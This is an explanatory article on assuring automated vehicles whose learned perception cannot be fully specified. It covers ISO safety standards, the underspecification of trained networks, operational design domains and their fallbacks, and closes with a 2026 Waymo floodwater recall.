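# Assuring AI systems that cannot be fully specified: operating bounds, governance and residual risk

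## What do engineers mean by a specification, a safety case and residual risk?

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that gives people grounds to believe a machine will not expose them to unacceptable danger. Aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, medical devices and cars all depend on it. Conventionally, engineers write a description of what the machine must do, build the machine, and check it against that description. The description is called the specification, and each statement in it is a requirement.

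A learned component disrupts this order of work because its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote. For example, engineers train the part of a self-driving car that picks out pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can list everything a pedestrian may look like. Carmakers, robot makers and regulators still have to decide whether to let machines with such components operate among people, and most of the vocabulary for that decision comes from the older practice.

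### Harm, hazard, risk and requirement

Road-vehicle engineers take their terms largely from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. *ISO 26262 용어*, an online glossary of one ISO standard, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance and automated driving, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (ISO, 2022). For example, brakes that release by themselves are a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often they release and on whether the car is standing on a level drive or on a hill above a crossing.

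A requirement states what a system must do but not how. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) gives the example of an autopilot in altitude-hold mode, which must keep the aircraft's altitude within some range. Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis, examining the environment and the requirements together for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. The resulting safety requirements constrain the ordinary ones. Nuclear engineers also fix a "design basis", the worst challenges from the environment that the plant must withstand, so even a nuclear specification covers conditions only up to a limit that somebody chose.

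Engineers use verification to check whether they built the system to the requirement, and validation to check whether it was the right requirement.

### One requirement, from hazard to crash test

An airbag shows the conventional method at its best. ISO 26262 is the main standard for vehicle electronics that can fail dangerously. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers its concept phase, in which engineers define the system, carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and develop a safety concept. For an airbag, they first describe the sensors, controller, igniter and bag, then list what could go wrong. The bag may fail to inflate in a crash, or it may inflate during normal driving. A design that makes one of these failures less likely tends to make the other more likely.

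Engineers rate each event by its severity and by what ISO calls exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, and level D brings the most stringent measures under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018).

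Suppose the analysis sets the goal that the airbag fires within 20 milliseconds of a severe frontal impact, and never without one. The engineers allot 4 milliseconds to the sensor, 12 to the software and 4 to the igniter. The software then has its own requirement. If deceleration exceeds a set threshold in three successive readings, and a second sensor agrees, the software must send the firing signal within 12 milliseconds. A programmer can implement that in a few lines of code built around an if-statement. A reviewer can trace the if-statement back, step by step, to the hazard of the driver's head hitting the steering wheel.

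Testing goes back up through the same levels. Engineers feed recorded crash and pothole signals to the code and measure branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that the tests execute. To cover both branches of an if-statement, at least one test must fire the airbag and at least one must not. Next they run the software on the real controller, time it, and cut a sensor wire to see what happens. Finally they drive a car into a barrier. In a diagram, the steps from hazard down to code and back up to crash test form a V, with each test opposite the requirement it checks. ISO based the whole ISO 26262 series on this V-model.

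Nearly all of that is verification. If the car slides under the back of a lorry, the bumper meets nothing, deceleration builds up slowly, and the readings cross the threshold too late. The requirement was wrong for that crash, even though every test may have passed.

### The 4+1 principles

An error of this kind contributed to two deaths at Warsaw airport on 14 September 1993. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) describes the accident. An Airbus A320 must not deploy its spoilers or thrust reversers in the air. Put simply, its software allowed the spoilers to deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required the weight condition. The crew expected a crosswind and landed banked to the right, but they met a tailwind. Only one landing gear took weight, and its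 wheel slid over the wet runway without reaching 72 knots. Neither condition was met, the pilots could not override the software, and the aircraft hit an embankment.

The software met its specification. The high-level requirement, that the aircraft must not use air braking until it is on the ground, was also sound. The mistake was in translating "on the ground" into weights and wheel speeds.

Hawkins and colleagues looked for what the software safety standards of different industries have in common and arrived at four principles, with a further one that cuts across them:

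1. Engineers must define safety requirements that address the software's own contribution to the hazards of the whole system. Some infusion pumps suffered from "key bounce", in which the software registered one keystroke as several and a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. A general demand for correct software can miss a specific danger like that.
2. They must preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into finer ones. At Warsaw the intent got lost.
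3. They must satisfy the requirements, and have evidence that they did. The probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander was software that shut down the descent engines too early, and its testers had not adequately stressed it with transient signals from the touchdown sensors.
4. They must find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that comes in with the design or through coding errors. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot activity. One accelerometer had failed four years earlier. After a restart the software no longer treated it as faulty, and when the backup failed as well, the software went back to the broken one.

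The extra principle, the "+1", is that the more the software contributes to the risk, the stronger the evidence for confidence in it should be. If the Boeing 777's primary flight computer fails, the crew may lose control with no backup, so Boeing used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, so the engineers could hold the software to a lower standard.

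That relief depends on the systems failing independently. If each of two systems fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million demands only if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), where A and B are the two failures. ISO calls failures dependent when this equation does not hold, and a shared power supply is enough to make them dependent.

Hawkins and colleagues found that the standards support some principles better than others, with all of them good on satisfying requirements and weakest on hazard analysis of the software itself. They also concede that the first high-level requirement cannot contain all the necessary information, because later design decisions call for detail that nobody could have known at the start. A complete specification was therefore an ideal in conventional engineering too, but it was workable because engineers wrote the detail themselves and could inspect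 it. They cannot do this in the same way with behaviour that a system learned from data.

### Faults, insufficiencies and AI

Three ISO documents cover different dangers in a modern car. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which the car departs from what its designers intended. A cracked joint in an airbag sensor is a fault, the false reading it produces in a crash is an error, and the airbag not inflating is a failure. Failures can be random, when hardware breaks by chance, or systematic, when a mistake in design or production causes them.

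ISO 26262 assumes that a car's intended behaviour is not itself dangerous, as ISO notes in ISO 21448. ISO wrote the newer standard, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", to address that assumption. ISO 21448 uses the older standard's definition of a hazard but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so the definition includes cars that cause danger when nothing is broken.

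ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The system has a performance insufficiency, meaning a limit on what it can do, in this case how accurately it perceives. The circumstance that led to the mistake is called the triggering condition. A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do. For example, if engineers incompletely specify the following distance for adaptive cruise control, the car may drive too close to the one in front even though every part works. ISO regards machine learning as especially relevant to these insufficiencies. It excludes airbags because engineers already have trusted ways of checking them.

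ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements inside vehicles and adds a lifecycle for developing and operating them. It also covers AI that isn't used for perception, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which falls outside ISO 21448. Hazard analysis remains under the standards for the vehicle as a whole. In an emergency braking system, for example, ISO 26262 covers a dead radar chip and ISO 21448 covers a misread sign. If the perception software misreads the sign because its training data held too few like it, ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the data.

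None of these texts is final. ISO closed comments on a working draft of the next ISO 26262 vocabulary in March 2026, and it lists ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised".

### What remains after the work

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs a car's whole driving task while it is active. It normally has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it should work, such as motorways in dry weather at up to 100 km/h. ISO includes the system's own state in these conditions, including its speed and what its sensors can perceive. Of the standard levels of driving automation, only the highest, level 5, has no such limits.

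Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have taken all their protective measures. Even if the airbag system has two sensors and passes every test, both sensors could still fail in the same crash.

Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts". For example, people accept airbags that sometimes bruise the drivers they save, but not airbags that sometimes spray metal fragments. To make this judgement checkable, engineers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, with the figure taken from traffic statistics. People disagree about which criterion is right.

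A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For the airbag, the claim is that it fires in time, the evidence is the timing measurements and crash tests, and one assumption might be that the driver wears a seat belt. In *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013) build such arguments on their own principles.

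Conventional systems have always carried residual risk. The stated purpose of the integrity levels in ISO 26262 is to avoid "unreasonable residual risk", which implies that some risk will remain. That remaining risk has sometimes been considerable. Between 2005 and 2009, as Hawkins and colleagues recount, the US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which are ordinary hospital equipment. About 1% of the reports concerned deaths and 34% serious injuries. The figures cover all kinds of pump problems, so they do not measure how much harm the software did.

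More of the argument now rests on openly accepting the remaining risk. An airbag engineer who applies the measures for the right integrity level can rely on the standard, and few people outside the trade ask what risk is left. In ISO/PAS 8800, however, ISO says that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would bring residual risk to an acceptably low level. It instead offers principles from which each project must build its own argument. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, propose extensions to the conventional methods and claim only that, together, these may go some way towards reducing the gaps in assurance.

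*Managing assurance deficits*, University of York guidance on autonomous systems, assumes that engineers will always have gaps in their knowledge and lists four responses: change the design or the requirements, restrict how the system operates, gather more information, or accept the risk. Engineers can also start with tight restrictions and loosen them as they gain experience. In an article on highly automated driving, the University of York does not expect a technically perfect system any time soon, and concludes that safe deployment will depend heavily on operations, management and governance.

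The safety argument for a system with learned components therefore rests on operating bounds, governance and the open acceptance of residual risk. Operating bounds are the stated conditions of use, together with the monitors and fallbacks that keep the system inside them. They are meant to narrow the question of safety to one that evidence can answer, since a company cannot test a car against everything but can test it on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Governance is meant to correct problems after release, through people who watch the system in use, find what the tests missed and have the authority to stop it. For residual risk to be accepted openly, someone accountable has to decide, on stated grounds, that the remaining danger is tolerable. The company does not make that judgement alone. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes governments and authorities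 as representing society's expectations about residual risk through standards and regulation.

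## Why can the behaviour of a learned system not be fully specified?

The airbag requirement could be written as a few lines of code because a deceleration threshold means the same thing to everyone who reads it. A car that drives itself through a city must detect pedestrians, which is harder to specify for three separate reasons. Nobody can list every situation in which the car will meet a pedestrian. People recognise pedestrians easily but cannot turn that ability into complete rules. And when engineers train a network on examples instead of writing rules, the examples do not determine which of many possible behaviours the network will learn. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

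### An attempt at the requirement

A first draft of a requirement might be that the system shall detect every pedestrian ahead. Strictly, a pedestrian is someone on foot, which excludes wheelchair users, so the engineers might change the word to "person" and start adding conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system called SMIRK, has a more careful version, which applies to pedestrians within 50 metres of the car and in the camera's field of view. The software must identify them in any upright pose, whatever their size or appearance, and must perform as required in every situation the car may encounter in its operational design domain. The developers added the conditions on size and appearance only after a formal inspection of the document. They did not design SMIRK for people sitting or lying on the road.

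A requirement to detect pedestrians is hard to specify because people can be partly hidden. If it covers any visible part of a person, no camera can satisfy it, since an elbow at 50 metres may fill only a few pixels. If it covers only people who are at least 30% visible, it excludes a child who is 20% visible between two parked vans and about to step into the road.

A specification that covers people "whatever their appearance" includes someone in a foam dinosaur suit, but a programmer cannot implement it. Read literally, it also includes a person disguised as a hedge.

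A woman pushing a bicycle is on foot, so she counts as a pedestrian. But from the side she looks much like a cyclist, and she may become one within a second or two. The car would predict a different speed and path for a cyclist.

Then a bus pulls up with a life-size photograph of a runner on its side. The engineers can restrict the requirement to real, three-dimensional people, but they still have to explain how the software should recognise them. If it relies on depth measurements, it will count a shop mannequin on the pavement as a person.

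### The open world

Engineers use "open context" for a setting that nobody can describe completely in advance. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) class city traffic as an open context because it is too complex at any given moment and keeps changing. They expect new kinds of inner-city transport to appear and people to behave differently around automated cars. Pedestrians who learn that such cars always brake may step out in front of them more often, which would make a list of situations that was good at launch out of date.

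Even the foreseeable situations are too numerous to write out. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) sets out what a specification of "pedestrian" should contain, including pose, extent, movement, activity, lighting, occlusion, clothing, the density of foot traffic and the wider situation. If engineers divided each of those nine into only ten grades, they would have a billion combinations, and checking one every second would take about 32 years. The combinations would include the dinosaur suit only if somebody had thought to list it under clothing. SMIRK's requirement refers to "all situations" without listing them.

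Some triggering conditions are easy to guess, such as poor light for a camera. But in *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider complicated interactions between the state of the environment and the state of the system difficult or impossible to predict. For systems this complex, they expect some triggering conditions to remain unknown whatever the engineers do.

### The semantic gap

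Even with a full list of situations, an engineer would still have to specify what the car should do in each one and which objects count as people. Burton and colleagues define the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend, often implicitly and ambiguously, and the explicit specification engineers use to build the system. They count among its causes the open world, the complexity of the system itself and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The transfer of decisions would cause problems even in a closed world.

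Carmakers never needed to define considerate driving, because drivers used their own judgement. Most drivers know roughly how long to wait behind a slow cyclist before overtaking, and that the answer changes if a full bus is waiting behind them. A driverless car needs an explicit answer. It also needs one for situations where no action is completely safe, since nobody is there to take over.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a "grounding" problem in specifying what a pedestrian is. An engineer can define a pedestrian as an arrangement of head, torso, arms and legs, but "leg" is no easier to define than "pedestrian", and the camera supplies only numbers for the brightness and colour of pixels. The definition would also wrongly include the runner on the bus and miss the person in the dinosaur suit. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of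 Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), from a 2024 seminar of safety and machine learning specialists, lists the mapping from the meaning of a safety requirement to its implementation in pixels as an open challenge.

Practitioners seem to accept less than a full specification. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) thought it "quite hard" to have precise specifications for every function of an automated car. The engineer's team used high-level measures such as safety, performance and comfort, which they did not consider specifications in the traditional sense.

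### Data instead of rules

With machine learning, engineers do not have to write the definition. Annotators draw boxes around the people in many thousands of photographs, and a training program adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) until its output closely matches the boxes. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes providing such examples as the way machine learning engineers specify the concept of a pedestrian. If the annotators label the woman with the bicycle differently, the specification is inconsistent.

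*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator by the British safety consultancy Adelard, also treats the training data as the specification. Adelard adds that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. So engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify.

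The training examples don't determine a single behaviour, either. Suppose that in every training photograph the pedestrians are on pavements or crossings. One network learns the shape of human bodies, and another learns to look for upright things on pavements and crossings. Both may score 99% on new photographs from the same streets, but they give different answers when somebody walks along the hard shoulder of a motorway. Testers could not have predicted this difference from the scores.

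D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning data kept back from training. If L(f) is the average error of a model f on such data, and f₀ is a good reference model, the equally good models are all those with

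L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The training process picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from biased data, where the best-scoring model has to be wrong. In one such case a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. With underspecification, a model that has learned the right thing may well be in the set, but training may return another.

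Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. On a set of photographs showing everyday objects in varied settings, two copies gave different answers about 51% of the time, compared with about 25% on standard photographs of the same classes of object.

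Pixelation this severe is an extreme test, and these were not driving systems. A larger model with far more training data reached 55.5% on the pixelated images and its copies varied less, but the spread between them was still about nine times as large as on the standard test. More data seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict what a car would do, such as steer left slowly, in 2,131 scenes from real traffic. Each scene was reduced to a graph of where the objects were and how they moved. All 100 tree-based models performed within 2% of each other, and 32 of the 116 graph neural networks came within 5% of the best one. Estimates of which features each model relied on differed substantially within both groups. A developer who inspects one good model and likes its apparent reasons therefore can't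 assume that the next training run will produce the same reasons. The scenes were simplified graphs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a network that works on camera images.

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many good models of the same data, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between how many such models there are, how often they disagree on single inputs, and whether they use different evidence for the same answer. For example, two detectors can agree on every pedestrian in the test set but rely on different evidence.

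D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the ordinary score does not cover. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest such test that can decide between two candidates. Both are useful, but somebody has to think of a case such as the hard shoulder before testing for it, and in an open world nobody can list every case in advance.

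### Specification and performance insufficiencies

The pedestrian cases also show the difference between the two kinds of insufficiency in ISO 21448. If the requirement covers a person in dark clothing at dusk and the detector misses him, the car has a performance insufficiency. If nobody wrote a requirement about people hidden behind parked vehicles, the car has a specification insufficiency, even if its detector finds every visible person.

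Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hidden pedestrian in *What's Really Different with AI?*. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. They identify the specification insufficiency as the missing description of occluded areas that may contain people, and the triggering condition as a pedestrian in such an area. To fix this, the specification must first include occluded areas and a requirement to respond to people who may be in them. If the car uses machine learning, the training set must then contain labelled occluded areas.

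It can be hard to tell which insufficiency caused a learned component to fail. When the network misses the person in the dinosaur suit, one engineer may say that it failed its requirement to detect people, while another may say that the data were the specification and contained no dinosaur suits. For an airbag, engineers could settle such an argument by checking the written threshold. Adelard considers inconsistencies between the designer's requirements and the training data likely. It also warns that a system may meet its high-level requirements and still behave in ways that nobody expected or wanted.

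### What happens to the 4+1 principles

Hawkins and colleagues describe their 4+1 principles as the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. They all still make sense for a pedestrian detector, but each is harder to satisfy.

Engineers should begin by defining safety requirements for the software's own contribution to hazards, which requires knowing how the software can fail. An airbag can fail to fire or fire when it shouldn't. Engineers can also foresee that a detector might miss a person, but the useful requirement might concern people standing in front of striped shutters, and engineers may not know that until the detector misses someone there. Adelard concludes that nobody can identify every possible failure without a complete specification.

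Engineers should then break the requirements down while preserving their intent. The airbag team could divide 20 milliseconds among the sensor, software and igniter, but nobody knows how to divide "person" among a network's millions of weights. Engineers can instead write requirements for the data and the network's architecture, but Troubitsyna and colleagues say that how to derive these from the safety of the whole car still needs research.

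Evidence that the software satisfies its requirements is weaker too. Branch coverage is weak evidence for a neural network, because much the same arithmetic runs for every image. Test results also don't carry over well from one image to the next. Burton and colleagues describe a network that rates an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. The next frame looks the same to a human viewer, but the network rates the same object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. Engineers who test a brake at 50 and 60 km/h can reasonably guess what happens at 55, but Adelard finds no such basis for guessing how a network will behave between tested images.

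The fourth principle, finding and mitigating hazardous behaviour introduced by the design, is hard to satisfy when engineers repair a neural network. They usually have to change the data and retrain the network, whereas a programmer can correct one faulty line of code. Retraining can alter the network's behaviour on every input and introduce new errors, so engineers have to repeat all the tests.

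The "+1" principle requires stronger evidence where the software contributes more to the risk. Conventional standards meet this requirement mainly through stricter development processes, which reduce engineering mistakes. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues, in a chapter presented as work in progress, that stricter processes do not help if the model's own error rate is far above the acceptable risk. For a critical function on a large transport aircraft, regulation sets the limit at one loss per billion hours. A perfectly managed project can still produce a network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand. The white paper concludes that in such cases the system needs independent protection outside the network.

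### Is machine learning to blame?

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model, in which each test corresponds to a requirement. As Nolte and colleagues present the argument, a rigorous process gives engineers strong reason to expect a safe system before the final tests begin, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Learning from data undermines that rigour, so engineers have less reason to expect the system to be safe.

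Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning only partly explains why established methods fail. They attribute a major part of the difficulty to the open world, which affects any automated car, whatever technology it uses. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as judging whether a dataset is sufficient and understanding a model with up to trillions of parameters. Their example of a hidden pedestrian involves none of these problems, since the hazard exists before anyone has chosen a technology. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that such causes exist but not what share of real failures they explain.

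We can test both positions by imagining a driving program written entirely by hand. It would have no complete list of situations and no complete rule for considerate driving. If nobody had considered that parked vans can hide children, the program would pass the vans too fast, so Nolte and colleagues are right up to this point.

After a collision, though, the engineers could search the program, see that it had no rule for hidden areas, and write one. They could also show which other functions the new rule affected. With a learned driver they could add examples of hidden pedestrians and retrain, but they could not inspect the weights to confirm that it had learned the right behaviour or that everything else still worked. Koopman's argument is stronger here. The open world and the semantic gap explain why the specification is incomplete, and learning makes the omissions much harder for engineers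 to find and repair.

The hand-coded driver would also probably recognise pedestrians too poorly to be allowed on the road, so giving up machine learning is seldom practical. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy A Systematic Approach* that engineers can keep existing safety processes for autonomous systems but must supplement them, especially where machine learning is used for perception and decisions. That seems right for cars in which learning has a limited role. As a single network does more of the driving, engineers have fewer points at which they can set requirements, and Burton and McDermid leave "end-to-end" learning out of their proposals.

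### Non-deterministic or unspecified?

A learned system can lack a complete specification even if it is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for exactly the same input. People often attribute these difficulties to non-determinism, but a trained pedestrian detector is usually deterministic. Its weights are fixed after training, so it gives the same answer each time engineers feed it the same image, provided the hardware and software do the arithmetic in the same order. It has no complete specification because nobody has written down what the answer should be for every image.

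A non-deterministic program can still be fully specified. For example, one sentence completely specifies a program that simulates a die: each number from one to six comes up with probability one sixth, independently of earlier throws.

The frames with 83% and 26% are two different inputs, even if a human can't see the difference and the results can look random. This is why Burton and McDermid write of "seemingly" non-deterministic behaviour. Adelard explains why engineers still use statistics here. The failures of a trained network are in principle systematic, like those of other software, but in practice nobody can describe the inputs that cause them, so treating them as if they were random is more workable. The white paper on certified systems goes further and calls all machine learning models stochastic by nature. Chance does enter their training, through the sample of data and the random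 seed, but that doesn't mean a finished model behaves randomly.

Making a learned system deterministic helps with debugging but does not make its specification more complete. If a deterministic network misses a pedestrian, engineers can replay the recording and reproduce the failure, but however often they replay it, they will not learn whether the network would detect a different pedestrian.

### How much is unspecified?

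Systems differ in how far they depart from written rules. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, offer a way to describe this. Their framework rates an AI system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, in four pairs:

| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| System design | Underspecification; adaptiveness to uncertainty and change |
| Functionality | Range of tasks; complexity of tasks |
| Operating environment | Diversity; speed and frequency of change |
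| Independence from people | From intervention; from constant monitoring |

At level 0 of underspecification, engineers have encoded all the requirements as rules. At level 3, the system has learned most of them from labelled data or from trial and error under close guidance. At level 5, people have mostly given it high-level objectives. By these descriptions, the airbag is at level 0 and a detector trained on labelled photographs is at level 3. Porter and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean the absence of explicit rules, whereas D'Amour and colleagues use it to mean that training leaves open the choice between equally good models. Systems at level 3 may differ in how underspecified they are in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

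Designers sometimes underspecify a system to save time and money, or because several ways of reaching an objective are acceptable. In other cases designers can't fully specify the task, because the people who do it rely on knowledge they can't put into words.

The levels of driving automation rate a system on a single scale. Porter and colleagues object that a system with a low level can then seem low-risk even if it is highly underspecified or works in a fast-changing environment. Their eight ratings are plotted on a radar chart and allow 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. The ratings describe a system's character and don't measure its risk, but they can help show which parts of a safety argument will need the most work.

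### What engineers can still specify exactly

Conventional methods still apply to much of an automated car. Engineers can specify how quickly the detector must respond and what form its output must take. They can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program executing the network is free of certain run-time errors. Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt that formal modelling of whole neural networks will be feasible, but they report successful experiments in formally verifying components for decision making and path planning. They also see a role for formal methods in specifying monitors around the network. Some rules, such as those for keeping a safe distance, can be expressed mathematically.

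A few properties of the network itself have exact definitions. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) gives the example of robustness to small changes in the input. For a given image x, engineers can require that

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance δ of x

where f is the network's classification and δ limits how much the pixels may change. A network that meets this for a frame showing a pedestrian will not switch to "road sign" because of a slight flicker. But a network that calls her a road sign in every one of those images also meets it. The requirement that engineers care about most, that the detector should find everything relevant and nothing else, has no comparable formula. They can set numerical targets for how often it succeeds, but a target of 99.9% does not identify the pedestrians in the remaining 0.1%.

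## How is the system's behaviour kept within bounds?

Engineers who cannot list everything a car may meet can still limit where it drives and what it does there. A robotaxi's operational design domain might keep it off motorways and out of heavy rain. Inside that domain, further rules limit its behaviour, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. Engineers have to write both kinds of bound precisely enough for a machine to check, and the car needs something safe to do when a check fails.

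### How engineers write a domain

In ISO 34503, its 2023 standard for specifying these domains, ISO sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery elements stay in place, such as roads, junctions, signs and school zones. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. A short domain for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this:

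| Heading | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads in one mapped district with limits up to 70 km/h | Motorways, slip roads, roadworks, flooded roads |
| Environment | Daylight or street lighting; dry weather or rain under 2.5 mm/h | Heavier rain, snow, fog with visibility below 250 m |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians; own speed up to 70 km/h when dry and 40 km/h in rain | Junctions where a police officer directs traffic |

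The rain limit and the two speeds come from ISO's examples, and the other entries are illustrative. ISO requires engineers to define links between conditions, such as the one here between rain and speed. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

Under ISO's rules, when engineers include a general category, they also include everything within it. If they write "rain" without a figure, they have declared that the car can handle a cloudburst. If they include a district, they include every car park and school zone there unless they exclude them by name. The table above does not mention wind, so a reader cannot tell whether the robotaxi may drive in a gale.

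ISO accepts that no practical definition will cover everything that happens where a car is deployed. But engineers can drive every street in one district and look for underpasses that flood, which they could never do for a whole country.

A list of permitted conditions also does not show how common each one is, which can affect test results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with those numbers reversed, and 90.7% with the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the domain description so that engineers can draw test cases in realistic proportions, and demonstrates the method for obstacle detection on automatic trains.

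### Where the limits come from

Experts usually set the limits early in development. They can often give a sensible range for each condition but struggle to say how the conditions are connected, especially when weather is involved. Researchers have tried deriving the limits from hazards and from data instead.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets limits on the conditions in which a system may park a car without a driver. The method starts with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. It then uses a fault tree, which breaks a dangerous event down into its causes, to reach conditions that the car can measure, such as light, fog, rain and speed. A decision tree fitted to simulation results refines the limits.

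Some of the resulting rules look odd. In one branch, the car is outside its domain above about 44 km/h, but another rule places it back inside above about 57 km/h if there is little rain. There is no obvious physical reason why a parking system should be safe at 40 and 60 km/h but unsafe at 50. The pattern may reflect which simulations happened to be in the data, so engineers would do better to investigate such rules than to install them.

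Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole domain from recorded conditions. Each record is a point whose coordinates might be rainfall, light and speed. Around each record i they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 as a new condition x gets further away. They combine the functions into one score:

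α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

where N is the number of records. The condition x is inside the domain if α(x) is at least ζ, a threshold that they calibrate on records kept back for the purpose. Suppose ζ is 0.7 and a new condition scores 0.6 from one nearby record and 0.5 from another. Neither record would be enough alone, but the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the condition is inside.

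Conditions known to be outside the domain must score below a lower limit. If one scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the bell that contributes most to the score and repeats the check. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends and that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the derived domain converges as data accumulate. They also validate the method on synthetic domains and on an aviation case.

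If a car has driven at 70 km/h in dry weather and at 40 km/h in rain, a simpler shape, such as a rectangular box around those records, would also permit 70 km/h in rain. The bells exclude that combination. But the method can only set limits on quantities that were recorded, so it will not find a limit on standing water if no sensor logged it. Somebody also has to decide which records belong inside the domain, since a car may get through a condition once by luck.

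### At the edge of the domain

While the car drives, it compares the conditions around it with its defined domain. ISO says the car should predict when it will leave this domain, early enough to respond. The responses ISO lists include switching to a degraded mode with lower performance, asking a person to take over, and carrying out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which for a robotaxi usually means stopping somewhere safe. A robotaxi with no driver cannot use the second option.

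Suppose it starts to rain and the imaginary robotaxi lowers its maximum speed from 70 to 40 km/h. A weather feed predicts that the rain will exceed 2.5 mm/h in four minutes. If the car may need three minutes to find a legal parking space, it should start looking within a minute. Once parked, it alerts the control centre and stays there until the rain eases. If a cloudburst comes without warning, the car is outside its domain before it has started looking for a space, so the fallback has to work for a few minutes in conditions that the rest of the system was not designed for.

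Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had failures at different steps of this sequence in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached floodwater it could not cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The failure was therefore in the response rather than in detection. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the recall documents as stating that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop", and reports that the recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles.

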